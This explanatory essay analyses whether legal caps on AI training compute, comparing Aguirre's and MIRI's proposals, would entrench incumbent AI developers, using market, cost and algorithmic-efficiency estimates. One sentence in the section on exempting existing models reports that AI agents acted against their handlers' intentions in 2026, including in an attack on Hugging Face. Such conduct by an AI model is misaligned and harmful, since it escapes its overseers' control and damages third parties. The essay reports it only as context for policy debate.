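# Do Limits on AI Training Compute Entrench Incumbent Developers?

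## Training compute caps and the objection that they entrench incumbents

A training compute cap is a legal limit on how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one AI model. Most proposals for such a cap come from people who fear that AI far more capable than humans could end in catastrophe, and who want governments to stop anyone from building it too early. A cap goes further than existing rules based on amounts of computation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the EU's AI Act as an example of these rules. The Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but it does not forbid anyone to train them.

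Critics object that a cap would protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect. A firm that already owns a very large model would keep it, while the law would forbid everyone else to train one as large. The same objection applies to countries. Whether the objection is right depends a good deal on where the cap is set and what it counts.

### What a cap counts, and why reformers count it

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. During a training run, computers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the total FLOP performed measures the size of the run. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) instead measures speed. Nvidia's H100, the field's standard chip for comparison, performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second, so a single H100 running at that speed would need about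 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

Developers train models in stages. The first, pretraining, usually takes the most computation. The model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of data, and the result is called a base model. Post-training is any training after that, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but it uses the same kind of chips. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to draw out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If he is right, a strong base model remains useful for further development after its pretraining ends, which is one reason the objection that compute caps entrench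 incumbents has some force.

Most reformers would prefer to limit what models can do. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants superintelligence halted, explains why they settle for limiting computation. Nobody knows a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Training compute can be estimated before the run starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of active parameters by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its model V3. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which DeepSeek could have calculated before training began.

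Inspectors can also check a training run's compute from outside, because large runs need large numbers of chips. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, relies on this point in "How to not build AGI," a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Software can be copied across borders for free, but advanced AI chips are scarce and expensive, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them.

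MIRI lists several known faults in training compute as a measure. Better data or algorithms can produce a stronger model with fewer FLOP, and MIRI uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. The effect of post-training compute is less well understood than that of pretraining compute. People also disagree about how to count compute.

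In autumn 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers track a rival measure, perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wants them to agree on perplexity limits that they would not cross until they can monitor AI better. Such limits would register gains in efficiency that a FLOP cap misses. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity covers only pretraining, and that scores from different model families are hard to compare. Inspectors would also need the owner's help to measure a closed model's perplexity, whereas they can count the chips in a building themselves. FLOP therefore remain the more practical unit for a law that has to bind rivals who distrust each other.

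### Two proposals, a factor of a thousand apart

Aguirre proposes that governments impose two hard limits, both adjustable later. One caps the total compute that goes into any model's output at 10^27 FLOP, and the other caps a system's running speed at 10^20 FLOP/s. He roughly estimates that the speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s working as one system. It does not restrict how many separate systems a firm operates.

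Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* sets unusually broad rules for counting a model's training compute. The total includes data preparation, pretraining and every later round of fine-tuning. If the model was trained on a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation, the total also includes the compute used to train that larger model. Discarded trial models do not count.

The stricter plan comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Permitted runs of 10^22 FLOP or more require prior approval and monitoring.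 The treaty also restricts research into better algorithms and requires owners of any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100 chips to keep it in a declared, inspected facility.

| | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10^27 FLOP, cumulative | 10^24 FLOP per run |
| Further training of older models | Adds to the same 10^27 total | Up to 10^23 FLOP per run |
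| Limit on running a model | 10^20 FLOP/s | None |
| Reporting or monitoring from | 10^25 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Older models above the ban | No deployment | Use continues |

MIRI estimates that a training run at its proposed ceiling would cost about $1 million. At the same price per operation, a run at Aguirre's ceiling, which is 1,000 times higher, would cost about $1 billion. A cluster of 1,000 H100s working at 40 percent of peak speed would finish the smaller run in a month and the larger one in 80 years. A well-funded start-up could therefore afford any training run MIRI's plan permits, while only the richest developers could reach the limit of Aguirre's.

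The two thresholds also differ greatly in how many existing models exceed them. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Some were not at the frontier, including DeepSeek-R1, which they estimated at about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. The count is more than a year old and must have risen. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the size of training runs, projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a range of 103 to 306 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. All of these would also exceed MIRI's threshold.

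No publicly known training run has exceeded 10^27 FLOP, the cap Aguirre proposes. He noted in 2025 that this was more compute than had been used to train any system. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap.

That count of zero may be too low, because a developer that has disclosed nothing could already have passed 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and on that trend the frontier would have passed 10^27 about five months after Grok 4's release in July 2025. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and could complete a run of that size in six weeks at 40 percent of peak speed. Developers of closed models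 seldom publish their training compute, and where they disclose too little, Epoch AI has had to infer it from benchmark scores. The RAND Forecasting Initiative has asked forecasters whether anyone will train a model of that size before June 2027. Its rules for settling the question rely first on developers' own statements, then on Epoch AI's estimates.

### The objection as an argument

Call a firm or state an incumbent if it owns a frontier model or a large stock of AI chips when the cap takes effect, and a newcomer if it owns neither. An above-cap model is one that someone trained before the cap with more FLOP than the cap now allows. The objection then runs:

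1. Existing above-cap models stay in use.
2. Their owners can go on improving them.
3. Large chip stocks still buy an advantage, even though no single run may exceed the cap.
4. Newcomers cannot overtake by scaling, that is, by training with more computation than the leaders used.

So the ranking at the start date persists, and more firmly than it would without a cap.

It is hard to establish that a cap itself entrenches incumbents, because they own their models and chips, and can improve the models, with or without one. The cap does stop a rich newcomer from catching up by training a larger model. xAI was founded only in 2023, yet its Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10^26 FLOP. A cap of 10^26 FLOP in 2024 would have prevented that. But few newcomers can raise enough money for such a run, and the rest could not train a model that large even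 without a cap. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how open competition would have been without the cap.

The argument also has a gap, because a newcomer can overtake incumbents with better algorithms as well as by scaling. All four premises could be true and a clever newcomer might still win. Aguirre's plan leaves that route open. MIRI's draft largely closes it by restricting algorithmic research and allowing monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list. It includes these restrictions because a fixed FLOP limit constrains AI capabilities less each year as algorithms improve. But they also make it harder for a newcomer to use better algorithms to make up for the scale that the cap rules out.

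### Which premises each plan meets

MIRI's plan allows continued use of above-cap models that predate the agreement. Aguirre's plan, as written, has no such exemption. Keep the Future Human places any model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP in a tier that may be neither trained nor deployed until an international agreement lifts the cap. Published estimates put no existing model above that threshold, so none would have to be withdrawn. If a 2026 model has crossed it without public disclosure, its owner would have to take it out of service, though perhaps not immediately, because Aguirre's example timetable begins with a US request to halt new training runs and that step does not mention models already running.

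It is harder to predict how much an owner could improve a model under MIRI's draft, which allows 10^23 FLOP, one five-thousandth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Post-training has produced large gains in recent years. Based on OpenAI's perplexity figures, thezvi argues that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining, from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length. Those gains do not show what 10^23 FLOP can achieve, because the size of the runs behind them is not public and may have been far larger. The draft also limits each run rather than the total. An owner might do several runs in sequence, but inspectors would have to approve each one above 10^22 FLOP and could refuse.

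Under Aguirre's accounting, a single compute limit covers the whole life of a model. Grok 4 has about 5 × 10^26 FLOP left for fine-tuning, if Epoch's estimate is right, while a newcomer starts with the full 10^27. This appears to favour newcomers, but the treatment of distillation works against them. A newcomer that trained a small model on Grok 4's outputs would have to add Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP to its own total, so the cheapest known method of catching up would use half its allowance.

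Owning chips helps incumbents under both plans. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Neither plan would take their chips away. MIRI's plan would move them into inspected buildings, where their owners could still sell unlimited inference. Aguirre's plan excludes discarded trials from a model's compute total, which gives a small advantage to anyone with spare hardware. A firm that can run twenty full-size attempts would have to register them all, but if its staff pick the best and discard the rest, the other nineteen do not count toward the total of the model it keeps.

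The plans differ most on whether a newcomer could overtake the incumbents. From the first day, the MIRI draft would limit a newcomer's largest legal run to one five-hundredth of Grok 4's training compute, however much money it had. Aguirre's cap would let the same newcomer train a model with twice Grok 4's compute, if it could raise the billion dollars needed. Once several developers had reached 10^27, none could pull ahead by scaling and a latecomer could still catch up, so the leaders would be close together but the market would not be frozen. The full objection therefore fits MIRI's plan far better than Aguirre's, under which the main remaining concern is the advantage from chips.

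### What stays on top: firms, states or models

A model can stay entrenched for years without benefiting its developer much. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B are both above MIRI's compute threshold, and both are open-weight models, so anyone may download the parameters and run them. A ban on training anything larger would keep both useful for longer, but it would not give DeepSeek or OpenAI control over who uses them. Owners of closed models are in a stronger position because they decide who gets access and at what price.

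Incumbents hold different assets. OpenAI and Anthropic own leading models but rent much of their computing power. Amazon and Oracle have the chips but are not known for frontier models, and Google has both. A cap would favour OpenAI and Anthropic if it kept old models competitive for longer, but it would favour the companies that rent them computing power if it left chips as the main advantage. The ranking among incumbents could therefore change considerably while newcomers stayed out.

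Compute is distributed more unevenly among states. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A cap on single training runs does not change those shares, so some plans, including AI 2040, directly address how capacity is divided between countries. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up the American lead in AI. In one sense it does, because the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train ever larger models. But the models it had already trained would remain under American control, except for those with open weights.

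The draft also gives the United States and China more power than other countries. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, and each can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system. Inspectors from both countries must be on site and give written approval before any run above 10^22 FLOP begins. A laboratory in Brazil would need their approval for a job that 16 H100s could finish in about a week.

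## How entrenchment would be measured, and concentration without a cap

Testing whether a cap would entrench incumbents means measuring how secure their positions are now and roughly estimating how the market would develop without a cap.

### Four measures that can disagree

Market share is the portion of sales, users or computing power that each firm has. Turnover at the top is how often the best model, or the firm behind it, changes. Entry is the number of newcomers that reach or come close to the frontier in a given period. The capability gap is the distance between leader and follower, measured either in points on a test or in the months the follower needs to match what the leader already had.

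A market can look open on some of these measures and closed on others. Suppose three firms each release a model every six months, staggered two months apart, and each release is the best in the world until the next one. The lead changes six times a year, the firms split sales evenly, and each regains the lead within four months of losing it. Turnover is fast and the gap is small, but no other firm can afford a large enough training run, so nobody enters the market in ten years. Conversely, one firm might lead for a decade while a new rival comes within a month of it every year.

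The objection to caps is that they favor incumbents over newcomers, so the most relevant measure is whether new developers enter the market. Even if the lead changed very quickly among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that would not answer the objection, because all three are incumbents.

### Frequent changes of lead, few leading firms

The uncapped market looks highly competitive when measured by how often the leading model changes. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, 17 more models led it, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets GPT-4's long run as showing how much time rivals needed to match an outlier, and the shorter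 leads since then as showing that competition has become more intense.

These figures count models, and many of the lead changes were between models from the same firm. Epoch AI's scores and release dates also allow a count by developer. OpenAI led for seven months, from the release of o3 on 16 April 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro went ahead on 18 November. Four of its models held the record in that time: o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI regained the top score on 11 December and still had it at the end of June 2026. Anthropic and Google have also led since GPT-4 lost the top score, so the real market resembles the three-firm example, with one firm ahead most of the time. Neither Grok-3 nor Grok 4, the two largest training runs on public record, ever topped the index.

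Some of the changes in leader may be noise. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the confidence interval around GPT-5.5 Pro's score was about 12 points wide. Epoch AI counts a new leader whenever the top score increases at all, and says several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes.

The gap between leaders and followers is easier to judge in months. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Meta's Muse Spark was about three months behind the leader (3.3 points) when it was released in April 2026, and xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, released the same month, was nearly eight months behind (9 points). Epoch AI also estimates that Chinese developers have been seven months behind on average since 2023, and that the best open-weight models are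 four months behind in 2026. Lags of this length matter commercially, but they don't amount to a permanent ranking.

### Entry and the price of a frontier run

Entry looks less healthy. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries from 12 developers, including three relative newcomers (xAI, Mistral and Inflection). Only xAI and Anthropic have a model estimated above 10^26 FLOP. The drop from 12 developers to two exaggerates the difference, because the list gives no figure for several OpenAI and Google models that may belong in the higher group. Epoch AI also inferred some figures from benchmark scores, and those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average in tests. Still, Mistral and Inflection, which both reached 10^25, do not appear above 10^26.

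Cost is the obvious explanation for concentration without a cap. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the first phase of Colossus, the Memphis cluster that trained Grok-3, cost about $4 billion. A cluster of 400,000 Nvidia chips, under construction in 2025 and due for completion by mid-2026, would have cost around $17 billion. The hardware cost of the largest training run has historically grown about threefold a year. AI revenue was growing at a similar pace in 2025, so Epoch AI expected the spending to continue. Established developers can use that revenue to pay for the next cluster, while a newcomer with no customers yet must persuade investors to pay for all of it.

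Measures of market share show different trends. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run, counting only released models in Epoch AI's database. If that share is 50 percent, at most two developers can train at the largest scale, and if it is 5 percent, up to 20 can. That share fell from 46 percent in 2020, the year of GPT-3, to about 10 percent in 2024, so by this measure training became much less concentrated. But the five largest owners' share of the world's AI computing power has been rising.

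Both trends can be real. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications*, points out that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Customers then have more models to choose from even though developers have no more places to train them. The number of good models doesn't measure this dependence.

### The case that a cap levels the market

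A cap on training compute limits how much anyone can legally spend on a run, and the price of a run at the cap falls every year as hardware improves. Followers who could never keep up with the cost of reaching the frontier, which has no upper limit without a cap, might be able to afford a run at the cap. On this view, a cap would reduce entrenchment, contrary to what its critics fear.

About 290,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could finish a training run at Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100, including its share of servers and networking, at $24,000 to $48,000, so a firm would need $7 billion to $14 billion to buy the cluster. Renting it for the run would cost far less. Epoch AI also expects performance per dollar to improve by about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, an equivalent cluster would cost $2 billion to $4 billion after five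 years. In Epoch AI's median scenario for a market without a cap, the cluster behind the largest run costs $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI lowered that figure from about $300 billion because the earlier one implied too much demand for electricity.

The effect on a follower's relative position is larger still. Suppose a follower's budget buys a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP today and never grows, while the leader's largest run is 10^27. Better hardware alone would raise the follower's largest run to about 6.6 × 10^26 in three years. Under the cap, the leader would still be at 10^27, only one and a half times as much. Without the cap, if the leader's runs grew 4.6-fold a year, as in the median scenario, the leader would be using nearly 150 times as much compute as the follower. The difference in ability would be much smaller, since each doubling of compute brings only a modest improvement. A promising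 follower would also raise more money, but a small firm could not plausibly raise enough to close a 150-fold gap.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes what might happen across the industry if larger pretraining runs stopped producing much better models. He calls this point the pretraining frontier. Other developers have usually matched the leaders within months or a few years, so more companies would catch up if the leaders stood still. Chips would also become easier to obtain, because companies at the frontier would no longer need to buy so many of the scarce chips best suited to pretraining, and each generation of hardware does more for the same money. Researchers at the big firms would see a chance to push ahead on their own and leave to start new companies.

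Investors would behave differently too. Scaling laws let developers predict a model's performance from its compute and data, which gave large companies a reason to invest billions in a single developer. If progress came from uncertain breakthroughs instead, it would make more sense to spread smaller bets over many start-ups, as venture capitalists normally do.

Caputo treats this as one possible future. Another scarce input, such as chips specialised for inference, could quickly replace pretraining compute as the barrier to entry. Large firms could also find new ways to turn computing power into progress, for example by letting models reason for longer, generating synthetic training data with models they already have, or automating research itself. He thinks it likely that some company will eventually make rapid, regular progress possible again.

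### Would a legal limit act like a technical one?

Caputo's argument is about a technical plateau, where the leaders are stuck at the level their followers are approaching, and it only partly applies to a legal limit. A law creates the same situation if it sets the limit at or above the compute of the best existing models. Aguirre's cap roughly does this, but MIRI's would allow continued use of older models far above the level newcomers could reach.

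Chips might not become cheaper under either kind of limit. Firms that could no longer use them for larger pretraining runs would still want them for inference and experiments, and strong enough demand for those uses would keep prices up. The inspection rules in MIRI's draft also cover even small clusters, an obstacle that a technical plateau would not create.

A legal cap has one advantage for newcomers over a plateau, which might end with the next discovery, because it gives them a published target. A start-up can calculate the cost of a training run at the cap and show it to investors, though the investors would have to believe that the government will not raise the cap soon afterwards.

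Somebody also has to administer a cap. Caputo warns that if regulators try to preserve or create bottlenecks in AI development, they could artificially concentrate the industry and encourage rent seeking, where firms profit from the rules rather than from better products. His essay therefore supports the levelling argument on technical grounds but gives a political reason to doubt it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favours building the ability to restrain AI development, but worries that many versions of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise the work. He thinks the pressure to centralise comes mostly from the need to make everyone comply. A cap that is easy to verify should create less of that pressure than one that needs inspectors to approve each experiment.

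Progress has come to depend less on pretraining since Caputo wrote, so there is now some evidence. According to Epoch AI, the record ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. Followers caught up with the old frontier, and with less compute. In April 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5 eight months earlier. It used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is nearly seven times that. By then, however, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 11 points higher.

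More firms reached the level that had recently been the best, which looks like Caputo's mechanism at work. A few well-funded firms moved further ahead by other means, which looks like his caveat. This is only a partial test, because firms were still free to scale pretraining at the same time. But it gives little reason to expect that a cap on pretraining alone would bring newcomers level with the leaders.

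### How many models would pass each level without a cap

Epoch AI's model-count projection gives some idea of what a cap would prevent. Epoch first calculates the size of the largest training run each year from hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then spreads smaller runs below that one, following the distribution of training compute since 2010, and adjusts for how many models it expects near the top. From this distribution it draws a sample the size of that year's expected number of notable models and counts how many exceed each threshold. A model is notable if, for example, it sets a record or attracts many citations. Later versions built on the same pretraining run are not counted separately, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model.

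*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* instead divides a forecast of total AI compute among models of different sizes and gets comparable results for the near future.

| Models above | Epoch AI, median | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP, around the start of 2027 | 30 | 24 (12–38) |
| 10^26 FLOP, longer term | 235 by 2030 | 81 (45–148) by the end of 2028 |
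| 10^27 FLOP, longer term | Over 100 by 2030 | 27 (9–56) by the end of 2028 |

The uncertainty is large. Epoch AI's conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, has 61 models above 10^26 by 2030, and its aggressive scenario has 528. In Epoch AI's tests of the method on past data, forecasts made with data up to 2022 missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of five across four thresholds, and forecasts made with data up to 2019 missed by 8.5.

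The projection's accuracy since May 2025 is hard to judge. It implied about ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026. Epoch AI's published estimates place Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 above that threshold, though two of those estimates are speculative. GPT-5, which might have been expected to exceed the threshold, is below it at 6.6 × 10^25. This short list doesn't establish that the projection was too high, because Epoch AI gives no compute figure for Gemini 3 Pro or for the leading closed models of 2026. The true number could be close to ten or well below it, and the forecast of 30 for the start of 2027 is no easier to check.

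Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP to go from a frontier training run in 2025 to an average one for a notable model in 2030. If that is even roughly right, a fixed amount of compute becomes ordinary quite fast without a cap. Many of the developers that a 10^26 FLOP cap would hold back are therefore followers, which would otherwise reach that level a few years after the leaders had passed it.

Few of them would be near the new frontier. In the median scenario, 11 of the 162 notable models of 2030 use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The number is three in the conservative scenario and 56 in the aggressive one. The other forecast has 14 to 16 such models a year through 2028. Both forecasts cover models rather than firms, and one firm may train several of these models. The figure of three also reflects Epoch AI's assumption, made to get a plausible minimum, that only one or two developers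 keep investing at the top level.

### Comparing a capped market with continued scaling

A cap should be judged against the market that uncapped scaling would have produced by the same date, which might also be very closed. Suppose that by 2030 only two firms could pay for a $200 billion cluster. A cap that kept today's five or six leading developers roughly level, but admitted nobody new, would leave the market less concentrated than scaling would have, though no new firms would enter in either case. If 20 firms could raise the money instead, perhaps because investors expected enormous profits, the same cap would shut out real competitors.

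If a cap is set far below the compute used to train existing models, it becomes unclear what counts as entry. Start-ups could afford the largest run MIRI's plan permits, so hundreds of firms might reach the cap without any of them matching the best model already in use. Judged by the number of firms at the cap, the AI market would look more open than it had in years, but the entrenchment objection is about whether any of those firms could compete with the owners of the older models.

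## Exempting existing models from the cap, and proposals to cap them too

Lawmakers who restrict something often exempt what people already have, a practice called grandfathering. MIRI's draft agreement grandfathers models that exceed the cap but predate the agreement, and sets no end date for their use.

One practical reason Scher and colleagues give for exempting existing models is that developers have already published the weights (the trained parameters) of many above-cap models, and no authority could now stop people from running their copies. Inspectors could still prevent major changes to those models, because heavy retraining takes a lot of chips. MIRI adds that current frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", and that it wants the world to have the most advanced AI possible without a substantial rise in catastrophic risk. MIRI researcher Peter Barnett argues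 in *The Closing Window* (2026) that restraint requires smaller material and political sacrifices from governments if existing AI systems keep running.

Other plans also exempt existing models. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years on frontier training. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain the proposal in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Factories would switch from chips that can train new models to inference-only chips, so people could keep using existing models.

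The safety argument for an exemption can go out of date. MIRI's judgement was about the models of 2025, which it conceded might be close to some dangerous abilities. It expected an agreement to take effect one or two years later, and the exemption would cover any model that existed by then. According to Nautilus, many AI insiders raised alarm in September 2026, after AI agents acted in ways their handlers did not intend, including in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Barnett accepts that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters.

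The start date also affects competition. A developer that expected the agreement would want to finish its largest possible run before it took effect, because it could keep the model. Negotiators could discourage this by exempting only models trained before talks began, though inspectors would then have to establish each model's training date.

### How long an old model stays ahead

A newcomer that may not train a larger model can still train a more efficient one. Effective compute captures both: it is training FLOP multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms and data. Suppose the cap is C and an old model used R times as much, or RC. Count efficiency on the first day as 1, and suppose it then improves by a factor g each year. After t years, a newcomer's at-cap run has an effective compute of C × g^t. It matches the old model when g^t = R, so the catch-up time is

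T = ln R / ln g.

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 500 times MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24. The natural logarithm of 500 is about 6.2, and the rest of the calculation depends on g, which researchers have not estimated precisely.

MIRI uses a factor of three a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, but notes that more recent data suggest a much faster trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, also from 2024 research. Barnett puts published estimates between three and 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks more directly by looking for newer models that match an older one with less compute and converting the saving into a yearly rate. The results ranged from two to 400, with a median of about ten. The researchers consider the method quite unreliable because they had so few cases. It can also produce absurd rates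 over short intervals. For example, a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart becomes a yearly factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Where the figure comes from | Catch-up time for R = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 9.0 years |
| 3 | MIRI, after Ho and colleagues | 5.7 years |
| 6 | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.5 years |
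| 10 | Median of direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2.7 years |
| 60 | High end of Barnett's range | 1.5 years |

A successful product launch might bring an advantage of about 18 months, but an advantage of nine years is long enough for the owner to build its whole business on the model.

The slower rates are probably the better guide for a newcomer under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found in experiments that the gains from better algorithms depended heavily on the size of the run. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny run by current standards, the gain could be as low as 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. MIRI's cap is a hundred million times higher, so the lower rate doesn't apply to it. But developers found many of their efficiency gains while their largest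 runs were growing, and they might well gain less than the historical figures imply if they had to stay at one scale.

Progress has also come in jumps. Measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 compute levels, 72 percent of the gains came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A newcomer might benefit from another such change in its first month or wait years for one.

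Another complication is that followers learn partly from leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a follower advances through its own research and through what it picks up from the leader (diffusion). Diffusion fades as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. The model concerns rival countries, but the same should hold for firms. If so, assuming a constant g would make the last part of the catch-up look too easy.

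The formula also measures catch-up time from when the old model's algorithms were current, which may be well before the cap begins. If a cap took effect in mid-2027, two years after Grok 4's release, a newcomer using up-to-date methods would need another 3.7 years at g = 3, instead of 5.7. Delaying the cap wouldn't help newcomers overall, however, because incumbents would have trained larger models in the meantime. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year, each year of delay would multiply R by five, which at g = 3 would add about a year and a half to the catch-up time for the newest model.

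A model's FLOP total is also not a measure of how good it is. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 used less than a seventh of Grok 4's compute, yet GPT-5 scored higher on Epoch's index. At g = 3, the formula implies that a newcomer would match GPT-5 in 3.8 years, sooner than it would match Grok 4, the weaker model. The formula also treats the old model as fixed, although post-training can improve it. The results are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates of one part of the incumbents' advantage.

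### What the research ban does to the catch-up time

All of these figures depend on researchers being allowed to look for better algorithms. Under MIRI's draft, signatory countries would prohibit or closely monitor research that significantly improves the training of general-purpose AI or greatly reduces the compute it needs. The restrictions would also cover methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue.

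The slower progress is, the longer a newcomer takes to catch up. If the ban slowed progress to 50 percent a year, a newcomer would need 15 years to match a model trained with 500 times the compute the cap allows. At 10 percent a year it would need 65 years, and if progress stopped it would never catch up.

Some banned research would continue despite a ban, though it is hard to tell how much. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with an agreement to restrict research, but leaves open which research should be restricted. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

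Leaks would give little help to a newcomer that obeyed the rules, because MIRI expects the list of approved techniques for monitored runs to consist of algorithms that predate the agreement. A law-abiding start-up training at the cap would therefore have a g of 1 even if a secret laboratory abroad made rapid progress. The agreement's technical body would also test newly trained models to see whether the thresholds still worked. If training had become more efficient, the body could lower the cap, which would increase R and cancel some of the newcomer's gain. Everyone could still improve their prompting, because the draft doesn't count it as training. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting might make an old model perform much better, and the owners of the strongest old models would benefit too.

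Under MIRI's plan, the old models' advantage lasts about as long as the agreement, which has no end date. Scher and colleagues say the halt could last decades. They would consider lifting it once researchers had, for example, a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that it is still unclear which conditions should determine when such limits are relaxed. An investor considering backing a newcomer therefore could not tell whether the old models would dominate for eight years or thirty.

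MIRI says restricting research is normally a bad idea, but thinks a compute cap would stop working without such restrictions. At g = 3, the minimum size of cluster that inspectors had to watch would shrink by two-thirds each year, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. Efficiency would increase about 59,000-fold in ten years, so a run with the effective compute of Grok 4 would then take less than 10^22 FLOP, too little to need approval.

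*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly concludes that, in the long run, better algorithms are likely to let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, even if governments restrict frontier development. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances. By one estimate they cite, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors could prepare for a steady threefold improvement, but a breakthrough might come with little warning. A new approach to AI that needed far fewer chips than deep learning, the method behind all current frontier models, could make a compute cap useless.

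By the time newcomers catch up, training runs at the cap can reproduce the old frontier, which MIRI's agreement is meant to prevent. MIRI recommends keeping new models below today's frontier as a precaution, because nobody knows how far above it the danger begins. Critics of entrenchment must therefore either accept a cap that constrains AI less every year, so that newcomers can catch up through better algorithms, or leave newcomers where they are and restrict the old models to the same level.

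### Deleting models above the cap

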